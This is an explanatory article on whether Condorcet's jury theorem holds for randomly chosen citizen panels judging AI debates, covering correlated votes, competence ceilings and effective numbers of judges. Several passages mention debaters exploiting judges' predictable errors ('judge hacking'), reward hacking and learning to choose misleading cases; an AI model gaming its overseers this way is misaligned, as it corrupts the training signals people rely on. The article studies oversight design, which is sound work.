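# Does Condorcet's jury theorem hold for panels of citizens judging AI debates?

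## What does the theorem say, and why apply it to panels judging AI debates?

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that decide by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members' errors are independent, then the majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being correct approaches certainty. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the theorem in 1785. Many present-day political theorists use it to argue that large electorates can make good decisions even when individual voters know little.

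In AI debate, a much newer idea, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, often a person without expert knowledge, decides which is right. Researchers devised it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Some have since suggested that several judges might do better than one. A group of citizens voting on a debate resembles Condorcet's jury, so his conclusion might apply to them too, depending on whether the theorem's premises hold.

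### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. Each member votes for one option, and the option with more votes wins. The number of voters, *n*, is odd, so there are no ties. In a criminal trial, for example, the options are to convict or acquit, and which is correct depends on what the defendant did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives Condorcet's two premises in modern form:

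- **Competence.** Every voter has the same probability *p* of voting for the correct option, and *p* is greater than one half.
- **Independence.** One voter's being right gives no information about whether another voter is right.

Under these premises the votes behave like tosses of a single coin with a bias towards the truth. The probability that a majority of *n* voters is correct is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

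Each term of the sum covers one possible number *k* of correct votes, from a bare majority up to all *n*. The factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability that a particular set of *k* voters is right and the rest are wrong. The binomial coefficient counts how many such sets there are. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, the probability of exactly two correct votes is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the probability of three is 0.6³ = 0.216. The majority is therefore correct with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for one voter alone.

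The table gives the probability of a correct majority for larger groups and other levels of competence.

| Voters | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.55 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Why does reliability rise with every enlargement? Suppose that two voters join a group of *n* = 2*m* + 1. They can change the result in only two situations. Either the correct side was one vote short and both newcomers vote correctly, or the correct side had a bare majority and both newcomers vote wrongly. The gain minus the loss comes to

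$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{2m+1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

The sign of this expression depends only on the last factor, which is positive when *p* is above one half. For *p* = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.048, and going from three to five adds about 0.035. Each further pair adds less than the pair before it.

The probability of a correct majority approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent trials settles near its expected value. The expected share of correct votes is *p*, and its standard deviation, or typical distance from *p*, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For *p* = 0.6 this is about 0.15 with 11 voters and about 0.05 with 101. The majority errs only if the share falls below 0.5, a drop of less than one standard deviation with 11 voters but about two with 101. As *n* grows, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero while the distance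 between *p* and one half stays fixed, so the probability of a wrong majority also goes to zero.

How quickly this happens depends heavily on *p*. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, about 65 voters are enough for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time. If each is right 51 per cent of the time, reaching 95 per cent takes nearly 6,800 voters.

The column for *p* = 0.4 is the mirror image of the column for *p* = 0.6. By the same law of large numbers, if each voter is a little worse than a coin, the majority of a large enough panel is almost always wrong. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain by jury vote, uses Condorcet's formula to argue that larger appeal panels are more often correct. It also warns that larger panels amplify error when *p* is below one half, and that no mechanism can create competence the jurors lack.

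Condorcet's second conclusion, that the majority's probability of being correct approaches 1 as the group grows, has few defenders as a description of real groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it untenable, and revised versions of the theorem conclude only that larger groups are more reliable.

### AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI. They started from a limit on human feedback. People can show an AI system how to do some tasks, such as labelling images. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, they can't do themselves, but they can recognise a good performance. In still other tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. The researchers suggested having a second AI system look for the flaw and letting the first reply, continuing until the disagreement comes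 down to something a person can judge.

The basic game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each one trains to win as often as possible.

The judge can simply be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which is ahead at first because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater argues the point on which they think the other is weakest, so the debate follows a single line of argument.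 The judge needs to assess only the point where it ends, without comparing all the merits of Alaska and Bali.

In this original form, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters have often assigned the positions instead. For example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one debater a true statement and the other a false one in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. This matters for a panel of judges because assignment guarantees that one debater is trying to win votes for the wrong answer.

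The case for debate rests on a claim that Irving and colleagues regard as empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They support it with an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm that can perform only quick checks can judge single proposed answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If the same algorithm judges a debate between perfect players, it can handle PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which contains every problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

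Their example is a dispute over how many prime numbers there are up to some very large number. A debater who lies about the total must also lie about the count in the lower or upper half of the range. The opponent names the half that contains the lie, the debater splits that half again, and the process repeats. For a range of a million numbers, about twenty rounds narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

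The judge in this argument never makes a mistake in its one small check, but human judges do. The first experiment did not involve human judges. Irving and his co-authors used a simple image classifier as the judge, and the debaters could show it only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images. The result makes the idea plausible, but, as Irving and his co-authors pointed out, it has little bearing on people reading arguments in ordinary language.

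Later experiments with human judges usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used both procedures on comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the AI systems could read and the judges could not. Consultancy represents the ordinary way of training a model on human ratings, where a person sees one answer and the case for it, and nobody has an incentive to point out errors.

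### Why a reliable error is worse than a random one

A jury's verdict settles one case, but the verdict in an AI debate may also affect how the debaters behave later, because developers can use it in training. The debater the judge prefers receives a reward, and training makes whatever it did more likely in future. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provided the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task properly. The judge in that study was an AI model, but developers can use human verdicts in the same way.

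When verdicts serve as rewards, the pattern of a judge's mistakes matters as well as their number. If a judge is wrong in 40 per cent of debates because of random lapses of attention, the true answer still wins more often than the false one on any given question, so honest debaters earn a higher average reward over many debates. Another judge might have the same average accuracy but always be right on 60 per cent of questions and always wrong on the other 40 per cent, perhaps because of a common misconception. On those 40 per cent, the false answer is rewarded every time, and a debater trained on these verdicts learns to give it.

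The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, makes the same distinction. A procedure can average out random noise in human answers by collecting more of them. If people are systematically wrong about a question, more answers to it do not help, and the procedure has to ask different questions. Debaters may also learn to exploit predictable mistakes, a failure known as judge hacking.

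The cost of human time makes this worse. Irving and colleagues expected that people could not judge every debate, and suggested training a model to predict their verdicts and having it judge most debates. Such a model would average out many of the judges' random mistakes, but it could not distinguish a misconception they shared from the truth, and would apply that misconception to thousands of debates that no person reads.

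### From one judge to a panel

When Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018, they worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and would stick with a false statement that fitted their prior beliefs. The first remedy they listed was a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, which they thought "may be better than one". They did not develop or test the idea.

It returned in 2025 in the research agenda of The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and in line with human intentions. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the part of the agenda on human supervision, covers ways to reduce systematic error in human raters' verdicts, which it treats as training signals. One of its questions is whether alignment would improve through the "wisdom of the crowds", by "pooling the (confidence-weighted) responses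 of multiple human raters", so that surer raters count for more. Other entries raise the possibility of letting raters discuss their views before voting, and of having one copy of a strong model point out flaws in another's argument.

The agenda lists pooled judgments and debate side by side as ideas worth studying, but it does not explicitly propose a citizens' jury for AI debates. Carro and colleagues combined the two, citing the agenda as one of their reasons and noting that earlier debate experiments had relied on one judge per debate. They used small panels to keep supervision affordable. Even in the theorem's ideal case, panels that small offer modest gains. With *p* = 0.6, a panel of three is right 65 per cent of the time and a panel of seven 71 per cent.

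Organisers choose a lay panel by lot, or sortition, which means picking people at random from a whole population, as courts do when they summon jurors, so that everyone has the same chance of serving. They do this to get a group that resembles the population in its mix of backgrounds and opinions, and that no interested party has chosen. Selection by lot also satisfies the premise of an equal *p* in Condorcet's theorem without anyone having to test the judges. Before the draw, nobody knows who will fill which seat, so every seat has the same competence, which is the population average. Selection by lot does not guarantee that this average is above one half.

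Applying the theorem to such a panel therefore means answering three questions.

The judges may not vote independently. Secret ballots prevent them from copying each other, but they all read the same transcript, and whatever misleads one judge may mislead the rest.

The theorem assumes that judges are right more often than chance. Only experiments can show whether this holds for people judging arguments between AI systems that know more than they do, and the answer may vary with the kind of question.

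*Does the question have a correct answer?* Jury theorems rely on there being a fact about which answer is correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as their central philosophical commitment. UK AISI makes a similar assumption in its agenda, that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory, even if raters cannot see it immediately. This is easy to accept when the dispute is over whether a computer program works, but harder when citizens have to judge whether a policy is fair. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) counts plural and contested values among the five main obstacles to human supervision of AI.

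## Are votes independent when every judge reads the same debate?

Suppose the members of a lay panel read the same debate separately, never discuss it, and vote by secret ballot. No judge's vote can influence another's, so the votes are causally independent. Condorcet's theorem assumes a stronger condition, probabilistic independence, which votes usually don't meet when all the judges have read the same text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer probabilistic independence from causal independence.

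Suppose half of all debates are clear and half are confusing. Each judge has an 80 per cent chance of being right in a clear debate and a 40 per cent chance in a confusing one, so over many debates each is right 60 per cent of the time. The probability that two judges are both right is the average of 0.8² and 0.4², which is 0.40. If their votes were independent, it would be 0.6², or 0.36. Someone who learns that one judge was right should raise the estimate for the other from 60 to 67 per cent, because the debate is now more likely to have been clear. If the first judge was wrong, the estimate for the other drops to 50 per cent. The votes are correlated because both judges saw the same debate, even though they never communicated.

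The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated in 1956 that if two things are correlated but do not affect each other, their common causes account for the correlation. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) applies this rule to voting and points out that even the truth is a common cause. If jurors are competent, a defendant's guilt makes each of them more likely to vote for conviction, so their votes tend to match. The theorem allows this because it requires judges to be independent in being right, not in how they vote. Two judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time, independently, still give the same answer in 82 per cent of debates. Counting how often judges agree would therefore exaggerate their dependence. Dependence should instead be measured by the correlation of errors, the degree to which judges are wrong on the same debates.

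### What the judges have in common

Common causes can be unrelated to the question. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a trial held in sunny weather, which makes every juror a little more inclined to see the good in the defendant. A juror's bad night's sleep can affect that juror's vote but not the others', so it creates no correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared influences on how people think (such as a common language) and shared surroundings (such as noise or heat) as common causes.

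Judges in an AI debate share almost all their evidence because they read the same transcript. Unlike a doctor who runs a separate test on a patient, each added judge contributes only another reading of the same information. If the transcript omits a decisive fact, enlarging the panel will not supply it.

Choosing judges by lot helps with some common causes. Suppose that half the population reads a newspaper that misreported the matter under debate. Its readers are right 30 per cent of the time and everyone else 80 per cent. If an organiser recruits all the judges from one town where everyone reads the paper, the whole panel is likely to be misled together. If the organiser draws them from the whole population, each seat has a 55 per cent chance of a correct vote, whoever fills the other seats. The newspaper still lowers the panel's competence, but it no longer makes the judges err together.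 A national draw cannot avoid a mistake that every newspaper in the country has made.

| Common cause | Does selection by lot reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Transcript | No. Every judge reads it, whoever the judges are. |
| Speaking order | No. If the last word carries an advantage, it works on all of them. |
| Wording of the question | No. A slanted question is slanted for everyone. |
| Shared culture | Partly. The draw prevents a panel from a single profession, region or party, but beliefs common to the whole population remain. |
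| Shared media | Partly. The draw mixes audiences, but it cannot correct a story that reached all of them. |

The draw works less well if many people decline the invitation, since those who accept may have something in common. Even a perfect draw would not change the first three causes in the table, because they come from the debate rather than from the judges.

### The debate as an opinion leader

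Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) modelled this dependence with an opinion leader whom each voter copies with some probability. Kaniovski (2008) notes in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem* that an external factor, such as the quality of the evidence in court, can have the same effect as a leader. For a panel judging an AI debate, the debate itself can be that factor.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, sets the model out formally. Adapted to a debate, it has three steps:

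1. The debate favours one of the two answers. It favours the correct one with probability *d*.
2. Each judge follows the debate with probability *π*, independently of the other judges.
3. A judge who does not follow the debate relies on private judgment, which is correct with probability *p*.

Take the simplest case, in which the debate is as reliable as the judges, so *d* = *p*. With *p* = 0.6 and *π* = 0.45, a judge is right 78 per cent of the time when the debate favours the correct answer and 33 per cent of the time when it favours the wrong one. The average is still 60 per cent. Karge shows that the correlation between two judges is then

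$$r = \pi^2$$

The correlation between two votes is the square of the probability that a judge follows the debate, because the debate correlates two votes only when both judges follow it. If judges follow the debate a little less than half the time, their votes therefore have a correlation of 0.2.

A debate is only useful, of course, if it is a better guide than the judges' own knowledge. In that case a judge's competence is $\mu = \pi d + (1-\pi)p$, and the correlation becomes

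$$r = \frac{\pi^2\, d(1-d)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Suppose that judges on their own would vote independently and be right 55 per cent of the time, that debates favour the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, and that each judge follows the debate with probability 0.6. The debate then raises competence from 0.55 to 0.70, as the designers of AI debate hope, but it also raises the correlation between judges from 0 to 0.27. In this model both increases happen because the judges are influenced by the same debate, so they tend to be right or wrong together. The correlation disappears only if the debate always favours the correct answer or nobody follows it.

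A large panel can be almost certain to reach the right answer only if its judges are still right more often than not when the debate favours the wrong one. This requires *p*(1 − *π*) to be above one half. Karge's condition, which also covers votes among several options, gives the same limit when there are two. With *p* = 0.6, each judge must follow the debate less than one time in six, which means a correlation between votes below 0.03. People who hold a debate usually expect it to influence the judges more than that.

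The model is crude. Real judges do not either adopt an impression whole or disregard it, and some are easier to sway than others.

### Correlation between pairs of judges

A second approach says nothing about why judges err together and simply measures how often they do. If two judges have the same competence *p*, the correlation between their being right is

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both right}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

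The correlation is zero when the judges are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. In the example of clear and confusing debates, it is (0.40 − 0.36) / 0.24, or about 0.17.

Ladha (1992) showed that the theorem's conclusions survive some dependence between votes. As Kaniovski summarises the result, they hold if the average pairwise correlation stays below a limit, which becomes stricter as the jury grows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for very large groups, which still arrive at the correct answer if the average covariance between voters (the correlation before scaling) becomes small as the group grows. That may be realistic for an electorate in which each voter is influenced mainly by a few friends and relatives, since most pairs of voters then have little connection to each other. But on a panel judging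 one debate, every new judge reads the same transcript, so the average does not fall.

Kaniovski proves that *p* and *r* are not enough to calculate how often the majority is right. With three judges, the number who are right can be zero, one, two or three. The probabilities of these four outcomes must add up to 1 and match the given *p* and *r*. That makes three conditions for four unknowns, so many different voting patterns fit the same *p* and *r*.

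The table compares four voting patterns for three judges with *p* = 0.6. In the last three, *r* = 0.2. One of these three is the opinion-leader model, and the other two come from Kaniovski's formulas. His first pattern assumes that the judges have no three-way dependence beyond what the pairs produce, and his second is the one that departs least from independent voting.

| Judges who are right | Independent | Debate as leader | No three-way dependence | Closest to independence |
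|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.298 | 0.302 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.330 | 0.317 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.216 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.136 |
| Majority right | 0.648 | 0.628 | 0.619 | 0.648 |

In the last column, correlation does not make the majority less accurate, and Kaniovski shows that this is true of a whole family of voting patterns. In the column before it, the majority becomes less accurate as correlation increases. At *r* = 0.4, that pattern gives a panel of three a 59 per cent chance of being right, compared with 60 per cent for a single judge. In all three correlated columns, unanimous errors are about twice as frequent as they would be among independent judges.

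### The effective number of votes

Correlation always has one predictable effect, which is to make the share of correct votes less precise. Each vote has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of votes has covariance *r* times that amount. A panel of *n* judges contains *n* votes and *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the vote share is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\,p(1-p) + n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p)\Big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

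The vote share of *m* independent judges has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The formula comes from Leslie Kish, a statistician who worked on sample surveys, where the same problem arises when respondents resemble one another. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

| Correlation *r* | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges | Ceiling |
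|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At *r* = 0.2, 101 judges count as about 4.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would count as fewer than five. If the judges' competence is 0.6, the vote share of the 101 typically falls about 0.22 from 0.6, compared with 0.05 for 101 independent judges.

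The effective number of votes does not measure how often the majority is right. All three correlated panels in the table of voting patterns have 2.1 effective votes, yet their majorities differ in accuracy. The two quantities can also move in opposite directions. In the opinion-leader model with *p* = *d* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.2, enlarging the panel from 3 judges to 101 raises the effective number of votes from 2.1 to 4.8, but lowers the probability of a correct majority from 62.8 to 60.0 per cent. Five independent judges with *p* = 0.6 would have a correct majority 68 per cent of the time. When the debate favours the wrong answer, a panel of three is still right about a quarter of the time, by luck. A panel of 101 almost never is, and its greater accuracy on the other debates does not make up for this.

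### What researchers have measured

The most direct measurement concerns AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none is still its developer's newest. In two of the collections, a model reads two sentences and says whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each question already had answers from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct.

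On the first collection, the errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On the other two collections, they were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the first collection, where independent voting would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of those 1,000 questions, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. On the other two collections, the best model was right more often than the majority.

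Kohli also simulated a panel in which each model kept its own rate and pattern of errors but voted independently of the others. The simulated majority was right about 94 per cent of the time. Question difficulty explained less than a tenth of the 22-point gap on the first collection. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so a question that confused the models but not the people counted as easy.

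Attempts to make the models more independent had little success. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Models from different companies were nearly as correlated as models from the same one. Weighting the better models more heavily did not help much either.

Citizens may make the same mistakes less often than these models, which learned from much of the same text, because people chosen by lot have had different lives. Kohli's human data suggest that people do err together less. Ten answers drawn at random from the human responses to each question were equivalent to 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes on the three collections. By the formula, those figures correspond to correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, less than half the models' figures. If citizens' votes were correlated to the same degree,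 a very large panel would be equivalent to between 6 and 12 independent votes.

These figures probably understate the correlation between judges' errors on a panel judging debates, so they are best taken as a rough lower limit. Kohli treated the majority answer of the 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most of them made could not count as an error, and such mistakes are a main source of correlation. The respondents also read only a sentence or two, with no AI system arguing for the wrong answer.

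Experimenters can measure the correlation among human judges of AI debates only if several people judge each debate and the experimenters know the correct answers. With one judge per debate, they can estimate average competence but not whether judges fail on the same debates.

Outside experiments the correct answer is usually unknown, but the way a panel splits still gives a clue. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree visibly, with at least two votes on each side. For *n* advisers with competence *p*, the probability is

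$$1 - (1-p)^{n-1}(np + 1 - p) - p^{n-1}\big(n(1-p) + p\big)$$

If 11 judges vote independently and each has a probability *p* = 0.6 of being right, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least two will dissent from the majority. In the opinion-leader model, with a correlation of *r* = 0.2 between votes, the chance is 81 per cent. If a series of panels produces markedly fewer such splits than the formula for independent votes predicts, the judges may be making the same mistakes.

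Their work is a mathematical model without data from real panels. They say that before using the test, organisers must allow for how difficult the debates were and for differences in ability among the judges. Easy questions also produce few splits, because nearly everyone gets them right. The count also cannot distinguish a panel that is unanimously right from one that is unanimously wrong.

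## What does a large panel converge on when everyone reads the same debate?

Judges who read the same transcript tend to be right or wrong together, but a jury theorem can allow for this by considering one debate at a time. With the transcript fixed, only factors private to each judge vary, such as a bad night's sleep or some experience of the subject. Votes on that debate can then be independent, even though votes across many debates are not. In theorems that use this idea, a panel's reliability approaches a ceiling as more judges are added. That ceiling is the share of debates that lead a typical judge to the right answer.

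Suppose that each judge has a 0.65 chance of voting for the correct answer in 70 per cent of debates and a 0.35 chance in the other 30 per cent. Within any one debate, the judges vote independently.

### The Conditional Jury Theorem

Let *x* stand for whatever facts are held fixed. They may include which answer is correct, the transcript, or the heat in the room. The Conditional Jury Theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, has two premises:

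- **Conditional independence.** Given any value of *x*, one judge's being right gives no information about whether another is right.
- **Conditional competence.** Given any value of *x*, every judge has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.

As in Condorcet's original theorem, larger panels are more reliable, and their reliability approaches 1. This is because the theorem applies separately to each value of *x*, and an average of quantities that all rise to 1 also rises to 1.

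A judge's overall competence is the average of the competences on particular debates, weighted by how common those debates are:

$$\bar p = \sum_x P(x)\,p_x = 0.7 \times 0.65 + 0.3 \times 0.35 = 0.56$$

Condorcet's competence premise concerns only this average, and the example satisfies it. Conditional competence is much more demanding, since it fails if judges do worse than a coin on even one kind of debate, as they do on the example's debates at 0.35.

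### Dietrich's dilemma

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no choice of *x* makes both premises credible. Conditional independence is credible only if *x* includes everything that influences several judges at once, which for a panel means the whole debate. But conditional competence is credible only if *x* includes very little, because people who are usually right about a broad class of questions still get some of them wrong.

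The judges' votes on a particular debate may well be independent, but the organiser cannot know whether the judges are competent on it. If the transcript favours one debater so strongly that each judge has a 90 per cent chance of voting for that side, each judge's competence is 0.9 if that side is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. The organiser cannot tell which without the correct answer, which the panel is meant to find.

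Across all the debates that the panel might receive, average competence may well be above one half, but the votes are not independent. In Dietrich's example, anyone who learned that 99 of the first 100 voters were wrong would expect the last one to be wrong too.

Condorcet's theorem requires judges to be competent and independent under the same probability. Judges can be right about most debates and also vote independently on any given one, but this is not enough for the theorem, because competence here concerns a debate drawn at random from many, while independence concerns a debate already chosen.

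Dietrich thinks that average competence below one half would be unstable, because people who noticed that they were usually wrong could reverse their judgments. This is less reassuring for AI debate, since judges can notice their errors only if they later learn the correct answers, and developers want debate mainly for questions whose answers people cannot easily check.

### The Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem

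Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, avoid the dilemma by keeping conditional independence and weakening the competence assumption. Let *x* include all the common causes, and let $p_x$ be a judge's competence on the debate that *x* describes. The debate is truth-conducive if $p_x$ is above one half, misleading if it is below, and neutral if it equals one half.

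Their premise is a **tendency to competence**. All judges have the same competence in any given debate, and across debates that competence is ½ + *ε* at least as often as it is ½ − *ε*, for every *ε* above zero. For example, it must be 0.65 at least as often as 0.35. The 70/30 example meets this condition.

Under these premises larger panels are still more reliable, but their reliability approaches

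$$P\left(p_x > \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\,P\left(p_x = \tfrac12\right)$$

As the panel grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the debate is truth-conducive plus half the probability that it is neutral. By the law of large numbers, a very large panel is almost certainly right after a truth-conducive debate, almost certainly wrong after a misleading one, and right half the time after a neutral one. In the 70/30 example the limit is 0.7. If 10 of the 70 truth-conducive debates in every hundred were neutral instead, it would be 0.65.

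The reason that reliability rises on the way to the limit is less obvious, but the expression for adding two voters to a group of *n* = 2*m* + 1 makes it clear. Averaged over debates, the gain is

$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{2m+1}{m}\sum_x P(x)\,[p_x(1-p_x)]^{m+1}(2p_x-1)$$

Two extra judges help in a debate where $p_x$ is 0.65 exactly as much as they hurt in one where it is 0.35, because $p_x(1-p_x)$ is the same for both and the last factor, $2p_x-1$, is 0.3 for the first and −0.3 for the second. The total effect therefore depends on which kind of debate is more common. Tendency to competence ensures that, for every such pair of values, debates at the higher value are at least as common as debates at the lower one.

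The table compares the 70/30 panel with a panel of fully independent judges who have the same average competence of 0.56.

| Judges | 70/30 panel right | Independent panel right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 59% | 59% |
| 11 | 64% | 66% |
| 101 | 70% | 89% |
| 1,001 | 70% | almost 100% |

With 11 judges the two panels differ by only two points, so they would be hard to tell apart in an experiment with small panels. With 101 judges the difference is 19 points. For very large panels, Condorcet's formula predicts a rise from 56 per cent to almost 100, and about two thirds of that rise depends on independence across debates.

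Selection by lot fits this theorem well because each randomly chosen juror has the same probability of voting correctly on a given debate, equal to the proportion of the population who would vote correctly after reading the transcript. A large lay panel therefore converges on the verdict that most of the population would reach if everyone read the debate. Its accuracy is limited to the share of debates in which that verdict is correct.

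Organisers can use the result without a complete list of common causes. Building on a 1993 theorem by Krishna Ladha, Dietrich and Spiekermann also prove a version for interchangeable voters. Voters are interchangeable when an observer has no reason to expect one of them to be right rather than another. In this version, the proportion of correct votes in an ever larger group replaces $p_x$, and the conclusions are the same. Selecting judges by lot makes them interchangeable in this sense.

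### Jurors who share their evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, had already found a ceiling of this kind with a different argument. They reasoned that Condorcet's conclusion may hold if every juror sees the crime scene from a new angle, because the jury's total evidence then grows with its size. In most courtrooms, as on a panel reading one transcript, adding jurors does not add evidence.

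In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence. For each body of evidence there is an ideal reading, the verdict a perfectly competent observer would reach from that evidence alone. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to agree with the ideal reading, whatever the evidence is. They prove that as the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal reading. They also prove that the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the ideal reading is correct, which is below 1 whenever evidence can mislead. Their example of misleading evidence is an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the scene of a crime.

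In the 70/30 panel, a simple case of this model, each judge agrees with the ideal reading 65 per cent of the time, and the ideal reading is correct in 70 per cent of debates.

The ceiling also limits how much confidence a verdict can justify. Suppose that the two answers are equally likely before the debate. Let *k* be the margin of the vote, *d* the probability that the ideal reading is correct, and *ρ* = *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a judge agrees with that reading. Dietrich and List's formula then simplifies to

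$$P(\text{verdict correct} \mid \text{margin } k) = \frac{d\,\rho^{k} + 1 - d}{\rho^{k} + 1}$$

With *d* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.65, a verdict reached by 6 votes to 5 is 56 per cent likely to be correct, which is no better than one judge's opinion. The figure rises to 68 per cent for a vote of 8 to 3 and 70 per cent for a unanimous vote of 11. An organiser who treated the judges as independent, each with competence 0.56, would put the unanimous verdict at 93 per cent. If a court required 95 per cent certainty before convicting, no jury of any size could reach it with this kind of evidence. In AI debate, a developer who rewarded only unanimous verdicts would therefore still reward the false answer about 30 per cent of the time.

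The weak point in applying Dietrich and List's model to AI debates is its competence assumption, which rules out transcripts where a careful reader would spot the lie but most people would not. After such a debate, a large panel converges on the popular reading instead of the ideal one. These transcripts may be rare in a courtroom, but they could be common in AI debates if debaters learn to choose the cases that mislead people. The Competence-Sensitive theorem does not need the assumption, because it counts a debate as misleading whenever most judges get it wrong, whatever the reason. It is therefore safer to apply to a lay panel, though its ceiling on the panel's accuracy may be lower.

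Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude from the ceiling that a large panel can improve only if misleading debates are turned into truth-conducive ones. In Condorcet's theorem, by contrast, any competence above one half is enough, given enough voters. Discussion among the judges before they vote might turn some misleading debates into truth-conducive ones. Theorists have often worried that discussion destroys independence, but if *x* includes the discussion, the votes can still be independent given *x*. If discussion corrected a third of the misleading debates in the 70/30 example, the ceiling would rise from 70 to 80 per cent. It could also fall, if a persuasive judge talked the others out of a correct view. Discussion also makes it harder to compare panels of different sizes, because the theorem assumes that they face the same facts, and a discussion among a hundred people is unlikely to go the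 same way as one among five.

### A small correlation can hide a low ceiling

The judges in the 70/30 example are only slightly correlated. When votes are independent within each debate, the correlation between two judges is the variance of competence across debates, divided by the variance of a single vote:

$$r = \frac{\sum_x P(x)\,(p_x - \bar p)^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} = \frac{0.0189}{0.2464} \approx 0.08$$

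This correlation is as low as the smallest one implied by Kohli's data on human answers. Someone who measured it might conclude that the judges were nearly independent and that a panel of 101 would be right almost 90 per cent of the time.

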